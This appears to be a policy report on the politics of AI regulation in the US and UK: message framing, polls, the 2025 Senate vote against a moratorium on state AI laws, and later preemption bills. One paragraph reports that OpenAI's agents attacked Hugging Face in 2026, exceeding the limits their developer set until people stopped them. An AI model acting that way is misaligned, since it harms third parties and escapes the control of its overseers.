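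The national security argument appeals especially to Republicans. In the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll, *The AI Safety Majority*, Republicans were 11 points more supportive of export controls than Democrats. The argument has also drawn cross-party support in Britain. ControlAI helped draft an amendment on emergency powers that treats superintelligence as a threat to national security, and its 11 co-sponsors included John McDonnell, from the left of the Labour Party, and the Conservative Sir Desmond Swayne, according to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*. However, opponents of regulation also appeal to national security, arguing that a country which slows down will lose to China. Advocates therefore also need to show that their proposal would slow rivals too, or would barely slow their own country. Export controls meet this condition fairly easily, but a development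 pause in one country does not.

State authority is traditionally a conservative cause. Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican representative from Georgia, attacked a proposed moratorium on state AI laws in 2025 as a violation of states' rights. The labour letter, from the left, uses the same phrase against President Trump's executive order on state AI laws. This argument is about who should decide, so it can unite people who want different rules. But it is useful only for a short time, since anyone who sincerely believes in it should object just as much when a strict federal safety law overrides the states.

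Distrust of large technology firms also appears on both the left and the right. The labour letter accuses the administration of serving "tech oligarchs". Hawley is the only co-sponsor of a bill from the Illinois Democrat Dick Durbin that would make AI developers liable for harm, and he presents it as a way for parents to sue Big Tech. The premise, a standard reason for liability, is that companies keep the profits from releasing a product while other people bear part of the damage. It applies even if nobody at the company meant any harm. Reason magazine objects that nobody should hold a gun maker responsible for a murder. That comparison works when a user deliberately misuses a chatbot, but it is much weaker when the system does something its user never asked for.

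Religious arguments about human dignity appeal especially to conservative Christians. In May 2025 the evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez, who had both supported Trump, wrote to him supporting useful AI tools and opposing autonomous machines that are smarter than people and that nobody can control. Hawley attacked transhumanism, the project of surpassing human nature through technology, at the National Conservatism Conference that September. The premise is that human worth comes from God and does not depend on how well people perform, so a machine that outperforms them should not take their place. A lawmaker can accept this premise without accepting any estimate of the chance of catastrophe. But it gives little help in choosing a computation threshold or an audit rule, and it will not persuade people who don't share the theology.

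The safety groups' main argument is that humans could lose control of AI, and they gained a concrete example in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Hawley then sent OpenAI 16 questions and called its test "reckless". IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms* reported that Bernie Sanders planned a bipartisan briefing on the dangers of AI. In the simple version of the argument that García Martínez gives British lawmakers, AI developers should have to show that their products are safe, as other high-risk industries must for bridges, medicines and aircraft.

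The comparison with a bridge is the argument's weak point. An engineer can calculate the load on a bridge, but AI developers have no equivalent method for a system whose inner workings they do not understand. Until one exists, a duty to prove safety could amount to a ban. ControlAI would accept that result, but a lawmaker who agreed with the bridge example may not have noticed it. The Hugging Face attack only partly supports the argument. It showed that agents can exceed the limits their developer set, but people eventually stopped them, and the argument that AI could cause extinction depends on systems that people could not stop.

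### What lawmakers gain apart from votes

The political scientist Richard Fenno argued in 1973 that members of Congress want re-election, influence within their chamber and good policy. Advocates can appeal to the desire for influence and good policy even when few voters care about AI.

Personal experience helps persuade lawmakers. Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, called for a right to have deepfakes removed after somebody made one of her. García Martínez noticed that having a child who works in technology affected a meeting more than party did. The extinction argument makes the danger personal for every lawmaker, since holding office would not protect their children. However, each lawmaker shares the interest in avoiding extinction with everybody else and can do little about it alone, so it is tempting to leave the work to others.

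Lawmakers who take up AI early can gain personal credit for it. Hawley has his name on at least five AI bills, covering children, jobs, copyright, liability and dangerous models, so reporters and colleagues now go to him about AI. Jon Schweppe of the American Principles Project told Mitchell that members who had already introduced child-safety bills, such as the Tennessee Republican Marsha Blackburn, could use the White House's legislative framework to get them passed. But the first lawmakers to act also run the greatest risk of ridicule, and ControlAI found its first ten supporters the hardest to recruit.

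Kent Weaver argued in 1986 that politicians often care more about avoiding blame than about winning credit, because voters react more strongly to losses than to gains. Spencer Overton, a law professor at George Washington University, appealed to this motive when he told lawmakers that "constituents are looking for you, not for companies" to protect them, as SecurityWeek reported. Briefing members strengthens the appeal, because a member who was warned can't later claim ignorance. But members also risk blame if they vote for strict rules and investment then goes elsewhere. The argument probably works better on presidents and prime ministers, because blame for doing nothing is shared among far fewer people than in Congress, which has 535 members.

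Overton's remark also concerned authority. If companies decide which risks the public must accept, they make a decision that voters elected somebody else to make. Lawmakers who disagree about regulation may still resent that, and they might resent handing decisions to machines even more. But committee leaders reportedly resisted a special House panel on AI, which suggests that the wish to protect an institution's authority does not always help safety advocates.

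### One message or several?

García Martínez argues that an advocate who changes the message to please one party loses the trust of both, because lawmakers will notice the inconsistency. Her rule, "Don't make arguments others can't repeat," assumes that lawmakers tell each other what advocates have said to them, which is reasonable in a campaign that relies on them to recruit one another. ControlAI's list of signatories shows that the word "extinction" did not prevent success in Parliament, though we can't tell from it whether a different opening would have won more signatures or fewer.

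*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) presents the main case against leading with extinction. The researchers tested messages on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, while existential risk came last in every demographic group. They suggest this is because people defend themselves against reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers unconnected to their own lives. The researchers work for organisations that want stronger AI governance, so they had no obvious reason to make the extinction argument look weak.

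The first explanation is weakly supported. In a project called Many Labs 4, 21 laboratories tried to reproduce a classic experiment on reminders of death and found little or no effect. The third explanation has more support, but it also suggests that the ranking could change. Trippenbach and colleagues discuss an apparent counterexample, the 1983 film *The Day After*, which moved opinion by showing a nuclear war. They attribute this to audiences' memories of the Second World War and the pictures they had seen of Hiroshima. By the same reasoning, the AI attacks of 2026 may have made loss of control less abstract than it was when they ran their test.

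A larger trial reached a similar result about extinction. *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, by Social Change Lab, a British group that studies social movements, proposed experiments with eight randomly assigned conditions. Its British trial in March 2026 measured the willingness of 3,467 participants to act after reading about different harms. On an index where environmental harm scored 100, job loss scored 58, damage to relationships 38 and extinction 14. The index compares the topics but doesn't show how many people each one moved. The two studies differ on which nearer harm works best, since job loss ranked first in the other study but well behind environmental harm in this one.

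Both studies were about what would mobilise the public, whereas García Martínez wants a lawmaker to sign a statement after 45 minutes of explanation. An argument about extinction could easily fail as a slogan but work in a meeting. *Effective AI Outreach* reports a pilot in which people spent about three minutes on material about catastrophic risk, after which 79% said they were more concerned and 80% said they were more supportive of federal regulation. People who have just read a warning may say this partly to please the researcher, so these figures are much weaker evidence than a randomised comparison. In another framing study, *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, the most compelling story was an invented one about an identifiable victim of a nerve agent that AI had designed, which suggests that catastrophic risk can hold people's attention if the story is about a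 particular person.

The only large framing experiment on lawmakers discussed here found little difference between ethical and economic framings. Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff (2023) worked with a think tank, The Future Society, to email 7,355 American state legislators about AI policy. Emails with a story or expert information drew roughly 30% more engagement than a plain introduction to the think tank, and neither type clearly beat the other. Engagement meant actions such as clicking a link, which take much less commitment than sponsoring a bill.

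Research on other subjects also gives some support to using a single message for everyone. Petrova (2026), in *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion*, describes experiments in which AI-written messages tailored to each person did no better at moderating political views than one basic argument. *Nano-targeting or mass appeal* (2025), which reports a British experiment on climate messages run in March 2025, found that campaigns could shift attitudes with broad appeals, without hiding parts of the message from some groups. In a randomised test of messages promoting AI, conducted with 2,004 British adults, the consultancy Teneo found that a promise of shorter hospital waits was more persuasive than dramatic visions of a transformed society (*Persuasion with Precision*, 2026).

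The two sides may disagree less than it seems. García Martínez keeps about 80% of her pitch the same, experiments with the rest, and chooses examples to suit the listener. An advocate could open with chatbots for one lawmaker and cyberattacks for another, as long as both would hear the same account of the danger and the same demand if they asked. It would be dishonest to tell a conservative that a bill is only about children when it also requires licenses for frontier models. There is also little evidence that mentioning extinction crowds out other concerns. In experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that stories about existential risk raised worry about catastrophe without lowering worry about immediate harms.

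### What the polls show

Polls help advocates persuade lawmakers that a position is safe to take, so their sponsors and wording matter. Gallup ran its 2025 survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank founded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt to keep America ahead in technology. Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked whether "the government is doing enough to regulate the use of AI, or not", and 74% said it was not. The AI Policy Institute, which favours stronger rules, ran its own survey, and Fox News commissioned one on whether the United States should coordinate AI regulation with other countries.

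| Poll | Date and sample | Position | Democrats | Republicans | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute | 10–11 June 2026, 1,007 likely voters | Wants a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems | 88% | 83% | 5 |
| Vigers and Lall (Gallup) | 2025, US adults | Keep safety and data rules, even if AI develops more slowly | 88% | 79% | 9 |
| Fox News | 15–18 May 2026, voters | Coordinate with other countries | about 60% | about 40% | about 20 |
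| Quinnipiac University | 19–23 March 2026, 1,397 adults | Government is not doing enough to regulate AI | 88% | 59% | 29 |

The parties nearly agree about an off switch but disagree much more about the government's record. Part of the gap over the government's record may have little to do with AI, because Republicans were being asked to judge a Republican administration, but a majority of them still criticised it. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania surveyed 1,330 adult citizens in February and March 2026 and also found that majorities in both parties said the government had done "too little".

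The British polls point the same way, though advocates paid for some of them. ControlAI's survey with YouGov found 79% in favour of a UK AI regulator and 87% in favour of making developers prove that their systems are safe before release. As García Martínez summarises the survey, it attached no cost to either proposal. For *UK Compass*, YouGov surveyed 2,911 adults in December 2025 on behalf of Diffusion.Au and CPS Insights. In *UK AI Compass Report*, Diffusion.Au's executive director, Stone, argues that the British public has already made up its mind about AI and asks whether anyone in power is paying attention. One group of voters that leaned towards Reform UK held stronger views than others on children's safety and national sovereignty, which suggests that these arguments might appeal to a party that had no MPs on ControlAI's list.

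Support for AI safety rules can fall when a poll question mentions a tradeoff. *AI Safety Toplines* (2025), a poll of 2,000 adults by the progressive group Demand Progress, found that 76% thought companies should "be required to prove their systems are safe" before release. When the same people had to choose between faster progress with less government oversight and slower progress with more oversight, 54% chose more oversight, and the share who were unsure rose from 12% to 23%.

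The 22-point drop can't be attributed entirely to the mention of slower development, because the second question also replaced a duty on companies with government oversight. Gallup also mentioned slower development and still found 80% support, but it asked about keeping rules, while Demand Progress asked about adding oversight. How a poll describes the remedy may therefore affect support as much as mentioning slower development does. A clean test would give the same proposal to two random groups and mention slower development to only one.

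Most voters still favor caution when a poll question mentions China. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* found in April 2026 that most would choose stricter rules, although Republicans were more opposed than Democrats or independents. Balara (2025) reported for Fox News that December that eight in ten voters preferred careful development over moving fast to stay ahead of countries like China. None of these questions presented the downside as a lost job or higher bills for the respondent, as an opponent's advertisement probably would.

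### Are voters dividing by party?

Voters often take their view of an unfamiliar policy from their party's leaders. Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope (2019) told randomly chosen Americans that Trump supported either the liberal or the conservative side of a policy, and many Republicans moved towards the side they were told he supported. John Bullock (2011) found that voters rely less on their party's position when they also get good information about the policy itself. Neither experiment was about AI, but voters could split along party lines on AI too, since Sanders sponsors the best-known bill for a ban and Trump has ruled out mandatory licensing.

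To detect a growing split, a pollster has to ask the same question repeatedly and report the answers by party. The University of Maryland has done something close to this on deepfakes. It found that 83% of Republicans and 81% of Democrats supported mandatory labels, and overall support had barely changed since 2024. But party leaders don't disagree much about labelling deepfakes, so voters are less likely to split on it. On AI in general, a poll from April 2025 found similar levels of apprehension in the two parties, according to the Cobb County Courier's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*. Eleven months later, Quinnipiac University found that 49% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans were "very concerned". The questions differed, so these results don't prove that the parties moved apart.

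Voters already divide by party over how much government should do and whether to work with other countries. Wording also affects their answers about international cooperation. When Gallup offered cooperation with allies and friendly countries as an option, only 19% of Republicans preferred that the United States work alone. Republican lawmakers may find an agreement easier to defend if advocates present it as one among allies, but a deal on superintelligence would also have to include China.

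### Agreement on rules, disagreement on which rules

In the Gallup survey, 97% of Americans agreed that AI safety should be subject to rules. When asked who should write them, 54% chose the government and 53% chose companies working together, so some people evidently chose both. 72% wanted independent experts to test AI, and 48% wanted the government to. Senators who favour federal licensing and senators who favour an industry code can both cite the 97% figure. In another Fox News poll, 63% of voters lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly.

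Independent verification of AI systems has support from both parties, but *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the term leaves undecided. A California law of September 2026 sets up a process for approving verifiers but does not require any developer to hire one, so a member who voted for it can still truthfully claim to support independent verification. Illinois will require yearly audits of the largest developers. The FRONTIER Act in Congress would require an assessment every six months, by organisations that the Commerce Department licenses. Lawmakers still have to settle who pays the verifiers, what they may see inside a company and whether they may publish an unfavourable result.

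## How left and right combined against a ban on state AI laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing any law on AI models, AI systems or automated decisions for ten years. Marjorie Taylor Greene, who voted for the bill, later said she had not known it contained that clause. Less than six weeks after the House vote, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the clause. This was the biggest victory in Congress that AI safety groups have shared in. They won it alongside conservative family organisations, unions and Republican governors who agreed with them on little else.

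### The ten-year moratorium and the case for it

Congress had no general AI rules to replace the state laws, so the moratorium would have left a gap. The House put it in a reconciliation bill, a type of budget bill that the Senate can pass by simple majority, without the 60 votes usually needed to end debate. Senate rules exclude provisions from such a bill if they have no real effect on federal spending or revenue. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore made the ban a condition of federal funding. According to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*, his 5 June text tied it to $500 million in new funds for BEAD, the federal programme that extends broadband to places without it.

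The two sides disagreed about how much money a state would risk by regulating AI. The Star's *US Senate strikes AI regulation ban from Trump megabill* (2025) mentions only the new $500 million. Maria Cantwell, the Senate Commerce Committee's senior Democrat, said Cruz was holding the broadband programme's whole $42 billion hostage, according to her side's release, *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. Child-safety groups said that a state that took any of the new money and then enforced an AI law could also lose grants it already held from the $42 billion.

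The industry's main argument was that 50 legislatures would produce a patchwork of laws. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Cruz at a hearing in May that it was "very difficult to imagine" how to comply with 50 different sets of regulation, PBS reported. Google also wanted Congress to take over from the states. Dario Amodei of Anthropic disagreed, calling a ten-year moratorium far too blunt. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) sent the Senate a letter supporting the moratorium, together with more than 100 state and local chambers and trade associations for oil producers and meat packers. They pointed out that state and local lawmakers had already introduced more than 1,000 AI bills that year.

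The best argument for the ban is that people in states that choose not to regulate can end up living with rules their own legislators never passed. A company usually wants to sell one product nationwide, so it may build that product to satisfy the strictest state. The count of 1,000 bills is less persuasive, because most bills never become law. Reason put the number of state AI laws in force at nearly 100. Laws can also differ without conflicting. For example, a developer that reports an incident in time for New York also meets California's longer deadline. But some rules do conflict. Keith reported that Matt Schruers, of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, gave the example of online safety rules that require companies to verify ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do it.

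The Chamber and its allies also said that a moratorium would give Congress time to write national rules, but the proposal did not require Congress to write any. Companies freed from state rules would also have had little reason to ask for federal ones.

### How the opposition formed

The ban was so broad that almost anyone who had worked on a state AI law stood to lose something. In early June, 260 state legislators from all 50 states signed a letter asking Congress to drop it. *Bipartisan lawmakers from 50 states tell Congress* counts 130 Republicans, 129 Democrats and one independent, a balance that was almost certainly deliberate. Two AI safety groups, Americans for Responsible Innovation and Encode, organised the letter with Common Sense Media, Mothers Against Media Addiction and the Transparency Coalition. A Republican from South Carolina and a Democrat from South Dakota signed first.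 Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah who used to work at Google, called a decade, the length of the ban, "a lifetime in technology", according to Pluribus News.

Forty state attorneys general also objected. They enforce consumer protection law, so the ban would have taken cases away from their offices. On 26 June NASCIO (2025), the association of state chief information officers, published a letter opposing the ban on behalf of states, cities and counties. A day later 17 Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, asked Congress to remove the clause. They praised the rest of the bill and shared President Trump's wish for American dominance in AI, but they wanted to keep their own laws, such as Arkansas's ban on sexually explicit AI images of real people.

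Also on 27 June, Encode and three children's and youth organisations led a letter signed by more than 100 groups. The signatories included the NAACP, the American Federation of Teachers and the consumer group Public Citizen, as well as the Institute for Family Studies, the Minnesota Family Council and the Center for Arizona Policy. The letter is mostly about harms to children, such as sexualised chatbots and deepfake pornography among high school students. It never mentions catastrophic risk, the safety groups' main concern. Encode gained conservative and union partners by campaigning on what concerned them instead.

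### The bargaining before the vote

Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, became the senator whose support both sides most needed. Tennessee's ELVIS Act bans unauthorised AI replicas of performers, and the state's governor had signed the Republican letter. On 18 June, Blackburn held a public discussion with Cantwell and the attorneys general of Tennessee and Washington state about how the moratorium would affect consumers.

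Over the last weekend of June, however, Blackburn and Cruz agreed on a compromise. According to Inside Privacy, it would have cut the moratorium to five years and exempted certain state laws. Cruz said it protected children and creative artists, Blackburn's two main concerns. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Markey File Amendment to Strip AI Moratorium from GOP Reconciliation Bill*, Cantwell called the deal "Section 230 on steroids", referring to the law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. Encode organised another letter against the deal.

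Blackburn dropped the deal on Monday, 30 June. She told MeriTalk that the wording was "not acceptable to those who need these protections the most" and could let large technology firms exploit "kids, creators, and conservatives". She had accepted a five-year moratorium over the weekend, so her reversal and her reason for it are the best evidence that the outside groups affected the result. She then joined Cantwell, the Massachusetts Democrat Ed Markey and the Maine Republican Susan Collins in offering an amendment to remove the moratorium.

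Cruz withdrew the compromise and blamed its failure on China, Governor Gavin Newsom of California, a teachers' union leader and "radical left-wing groups", according to Newser's *Big Bill's AI Regulatory Ban Was Shot Down 99-1*. He did not mention the Republican governors and legislators. The omission suggests how conservatives helped the alliance, since mentioning them would have made it harder for Cruz to present the fight as left against right.

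### What 99 to 1 means

The tally greatly overstates how many senators opposed the moratorium. Cruz himself voted to strike it (The Washington Times, 2025). The one vote to keep it came from Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican who planned to vote against the whole budget bill. Cruz admitted that many colleagues "would prefer not to vote on this matter" (*Ted Cruz plan to punish states that regulate AI shot down*).

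The amendment needed only a simple majority, so with the 47 senators on the Democratic side in favour, four Republicans were enough to pass it. Once those four were certain, the other 49 Republicans could not save the moratorium by voting to keep it, and an opponent could have accused them of voting against child protection if they had tried. The same result was therefore possible whether four or 50 Republicans were convinced opponents of the moratorium.

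Republican leaders also had a reason unrelated to AI for dropping the clause. It was unpopular, and keeping it could have lost them a vote they needed to pass the president's main bill, the budget. Tillis and Rand Paul of Kentucky had already said they would oppose the bill, and the leaders could lose only one more Republican senator and still pass it. They later passed it 51 to 50, with the vice president breaking the tie.

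The vote does not show support for strict AI rules either. Blackburn objected to blocking the states before Congress had passed its own protections, including a children's online safety law, but she was willing to override state laws afterwards. The Republican governors wanted to keep the laws their states already had. The vote suggests that hardly any senator wanted to be seen defending a ban that gave the public nothing in return, and the ban's supporters drew the same lesson.

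### From the defence bill to an executive order

Supporters of the ban tried again that autumn, using the annual defence bill. This time Trump backed the effort publicly, according to Insurance Journal's *Dozens of State Attorneys General Urge Congress Not to Block AI Laws* (2025). Much of the earlier opposition returned. The National Association of Attorneys General's *Bipartisan Coalition of 36 State Attorneys General Opposes Federal Ban* (2025) records that 36 attorneys general wrote to congressional leaders on 25 November to oppose the ban. Bloomberg Government named Sanders, Spencer Cox of Utah and Ron DeSantis of Florida among the Republican governors who criticised the White House. Negotiators left preemption out of the text they released on 7 December.

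Four days later Trump signed Executive Order 14365. It created the Justice Department's task force against state AI laws and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of their broadband money, the same tactic Cruz had used. The Commerce Department was supposed to identify those laws within 90 days, but its review had stalled by May 2026, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*.

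The coalition won in Congress, but the administration may still have weakened a state law. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's 2024 act on AI discrimination. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies on notices to consumers. According to Broadband Breakfast, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, which opposes preemption, said the replacement removed many important safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits were probably not the only cause, because the act had already faced pressure from industry.

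In his order, Trump also asked White House officials to propose a federal law. According to Roll Call's *What to watch from Trump’s national AI standard* (2026), the proposal could not override state laws on child safety, data centres and the states' own purchase and use of AI. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a centre-right think tank, told Roll Call that the main objection to the moratorium had been that "you can't preempt something with nothing".

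### The White House framework and the groups around it

The White House published its legislative framework on 20 March 2026. States could still enforce general laws that protect children and consumers and prevent fraud, but they "should not be permitted to regulate AI development", according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI* (2026). They also could not penalise a developer because somebody else used its product unlawfully. Neil Chilson, who leads AI policy at the free-market Abundance Institute, saw the framework as "an attempt to build a larger tent", according to the Associated Press' *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026). It could also have won over some opponents through the trade that Nathan Leamer described, in which they would get child protections in return for supporting preemption. House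 Republican leaders considered a version of that trade when they looked at adding preemption to a package of children's online safety bills, according to PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption*.

Some of the conservative groups did not take the offer. The Alliance for a Better Future launched the following Monday. Its members included the Heritage Foundation, the Family Policy Alliance, the Institute for Family Studies, the American Principles Project and the National Center on Sexual Exploitation. Its chief executive, Janet Kelly, said that technology companies were spending millions to win "regulatory and legal amnesty" and eliminate state protections. According to Axios' *New conservative group launches push for tougher AI rules*, the alliance planned to spend its 2026 budget of at least $10 million on federal and state lobbying and on advertisements featuring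 parents, creators and workers. It calls itself "pro-innovation" and "pro-family" and asks for "common-sense" guardrails, so a Republican can support it without appearing to join a progressive campaign.

Supporters of the framework answered on 24 March with a letter urging Congress to adopt it, published by Independent Women (2026). The 32 signatories came from groups such as Americans for Prosperity, Americans for Tax Reform, NetChoice and the Consumer Technology Association. They argue that AI already improves education, health care and research, that activists have frightened state legislatures, and that inconsistent rules would discourage investment and help China. They also say that states should keep enforcing laws that protect children and consumers. This position is more moderate than the 2025 moratorium, and someone who expects large benefits from AI could reasonably hold it. The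 letter's weak point is that it gives no example of conflicting state laws. The signatories are also less varied than their opponents, since most favour low taxes and light regulation in general, although Stop Child Predators signed too.

### The Great American AI Act

On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. For three years it would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. These included California's requirement that developers summarise their training data and the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. In exchange, the largest developers would have had to publish safety frameworks and undergo an outside audit every six months, with fines of up to $1 million a day,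 according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

Trahan defended this trade in an interview in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026). "I will preempt, but only if we're setting the strongest possible federal standard," she said, and called preemption without such a standard a moratorium. States would keep full authority over how people deploy and use AI, including in hiring, housing and health care. She intended the three-year limit to force Congress to review the law.

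More than 130 groups replied, in a letter convened by Demand Progress, that the distinction between development and use could not be maintained. They argue in Check My Ads' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* that a company stops a model from explaining how to build a bioweapon mainly by training it differently, so almost any rule about a model's behaviour could count as a rule about its development. The draft's exceptions weaken this argument, because they expressly protected laws on activities at or after a model's release. The groups also argue, more persuasively, that a company could claim in court that an exception did not apply, and an attorney general with a small budget might give up before a judge decided.

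Over 200 state lawmakers from 42 states sent their own letter, led by Michael Moore, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Louis Blessing, an Ohio Republican. They said the draft would override state laws "without implementing a federal framework to replace current state protections" (MacKenzie, *Over 200 State Lawmakers Call on Congress to Oppose Great American AI*, Americans for Responsible Innovation). Their criticism is wrong about frontier safety, for which the draft had a detailed framework, but fair about training on copyrighted work or building discriminatory systems.

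Americans for Responsible Innovation focused its pressure on Trahan. It began advertising against preemption in Massachusetts days before the draft came out. Over the next month or so, it worked with Encode, Public Citizen, Demand Progress, Design It For Us and the progressive group Massachusetts Indivisible to gather thousands of petitions from the state's voters. According to Lau and colleagues, by November Trahan was preparing a new version, called the FRONTIER Act, that would displace only state laws weaker than the federal one. The campaign may have persuaded her, but the elections had also just given Democrats the House, so she had less need for a Republican partner there.

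By opposing the draft, the AI safety groups turned down nationwide audits that would have been more frequent than those in Illinois. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control, but he still rejected preemption, partly because states do more about child safety and consumer protection. In effect, he turned down a gain on his own group's main issue because the draft did too little on his partners' issues. He also had reason to be cautious because the audit duties would have lapsed after three years, along with the preemption. But somebody who cares mainly about frontier models could reasonably think that joining the coalition meant losing a good law.

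The 130 signatories were also less politically diverse than the alliance of 2025. Several large unions and many progressive organisations signed the letter, but of the five members of the Alliance for a Better Future named above, only the National Center on Sexual Exploitation did. The Institute for Family Studies, which had signed the children's groups' letter a year earlier, did not sign this one. Conservatives may have preferred not to sign a progressive group's letter, or the narrower ban may have worried them less. The figure of 130 also calls for some caution, because the list includes the "Minnesota House of Representatives" and the "Minnesota State Senate", which presumably stand for individuals who work there.

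### Why blocking is easier than enacting

A group joins a blocking coalition if it prefers current law to the proposal, whatever its reason. To pass a bill, the same groups would have to agree on one text, including what it covers, who enforces it and what happens to state rules. At a panel in December 2026, Fiefia and Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center both opposed broad preemption, but they disagreed about what federal law should do. Fiefia would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government and keep children's safety, deepfakes and fraud with the states. Butler wants Congress to match the strongest state protections in a national law. They could keep opposing a moratorium together without resolving this disagreement.

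Congressional procedure also helps a bill's opponents, who usually need to stop it at only one stage. This was harder than usual in 2025, because the House had already passed the moratorium and the Senate needed only a simple majority. But opponents of preemption have to defeat it every time it returns, because repealing a preemption law would be as hard as passing any other bill.

*When Diversity Works* (2019), by the political scientist Wiebke Marie Junk, examines lobbying on 50 policy issues in five European countries. Diverse coalitions were more likely to succeed on issues that attracted a lot of attention, while coalitions of similar groups did better on less prominent ones. Junk argues that an alliance between, say, businesses and charities shows policymakers that opposed interests have found common ground. But working with unlike partners also takes more effort and can damage a group's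 reputation. Her results suggest that the benefits outweigh these drawbacks mainly when an issue is prominent, as the moratorium was by the end of June 2025.

Geoffrey Lorenz (2020) studied interest groups' recorded positions on thousands of bills from 2005 to 2014 and found that congressional committees were more likely to consider a bill if its supporters came from many different interests. The variety of supporters mattered more than their number, which is a reason to doubt that 50 more signatures from similar groups make a letter more persuasive. Maraam Dwidar (2022) compared coalitions' comments on proposed federal regulations with the final regulations and found that coalitions had more influence when their members differed in type and party leaning.

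Members of a bipartisan alliance may also work harder for it. Heaney and Leifeld argue in *Contributions by Interest Groups to Lobbying Coalitions* that groups contribute more when they see support from both parties as a sign that they will probably win.

None of these researchers assigned groups to coalitions at random, so they can't rule out that popular causes attract varied supporters and would have won anyway. Groups may also look for allies when they expect to lose, which may explain why earlier studies by Christine Mahoney and Frank Baumgartner (2004) and Donald Haider-Markel (2006) found no benefit from coalitions, or even a negative relationship with success. The coalition's effect is hard to separate from the unpopularity of the moratorium, which threatened so many kinds of state law that it would have made enemies on the left and right even if nobody had organised them. Organisers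 still had to bring those enemies together before the Senate voted.

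## Campaign money, candidate pledges and voters

Most Americans tell pollsters they want rules for AI, but a lawmaker can still lose votes by supporting a popular policy. Whether that happens depends on how much the policy affects voters' choices (its salience) and how much opponents spend. In 2026 two donor networks, one opposed to strict AI rules and one in favour, put more than $100 million into American elections.

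### How a popular position can cost votes

In a hypothetical district with 300,000 voters, 70% favour strict AI rules and 30% oppose them, but only 2%, or 6,000 people, will choose a candidate because of AI. If those 6,000 also split 70 to 30, a representative who comes out for the rules gains 4,200 votes and loses 1,800, for a net gain of 2,400. A super PAC, which may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates, then advertises against her and moves 1% of voters, or 3,000 people, to her opponent. She ends up with 600 fewer votes than if she had said nothing, although 70% of voters agree with her.

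Her net gain, as a share of all voters, is *s*(2*p* − 1) − *m*, where *s* is the share who vote on the issue, *p* is the share of that group who favour the rules, and *m* is the share of all voters the super PAC can move.

| Voters who favour rules | Voters who decide on AI | Net gain from those voters | Loss to the super PAC | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2% | +2,400 | −3,000 | −600 |
| 80% | 2% | +3,600 | −3,000 | +600 |
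| 100% | 2% | +6,000 | −3,000 | +3,000 |
| 70% | 5% | +6,000 | −3,000 | +3,000 |

Winning over every opponent of AI rules in the district would help the candidate exactly as much as raising the share of voters who base their vote on AI from 2% to 5%. Advocates who already have 70% support therefore probably gain more by making their supporters care more about the issue than by looking for new supporters.

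People who base their vote on an issue may also hold different views on it from everyone else. Laurent Bouton, Paola Conconi and colleagues studied American senators' votes on gun control, which most voters supported. As their re-election approached, senators became more likely to vote with the gun lobby. The researchers attribute this to a minority of gun owners who base their vote on gun control, while the majority does not. In the formula, *p* was below one half among people who based their vote on the issue.

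A loss of 600 votes, as in the example, matters only in a close race, and most members of Congress hold safe seats. They have more to fear from a primary, where fewer people vote and party labels don't help voters choose. The example also holds salience fixed, but an expensive attack may draw attention to the issue that the attacker wants voters to ignore.

### The crypto industry's example

A super PAC can't afford to attack every lawmaker who disagrees with it, but it can spend heavily to defeat one or two and deter the rest. Fairshake, a super PAC funded by cryptocurrency companies, did this in 2024. It spent about $10 million against Katie Porter in California's Senate primary and about $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown in Ohio, and both lost. The advertisements barely mentioned cryptocurrency, since few voters cared about it. Brown might have lost anyway, since Donald Trump won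 Ohio easily, but other politicians only need to suspect that the money was responsible to be deterred. The next year, Congress passed a law the industry wanted on dollar-backed digital coins, with votes from both parties.

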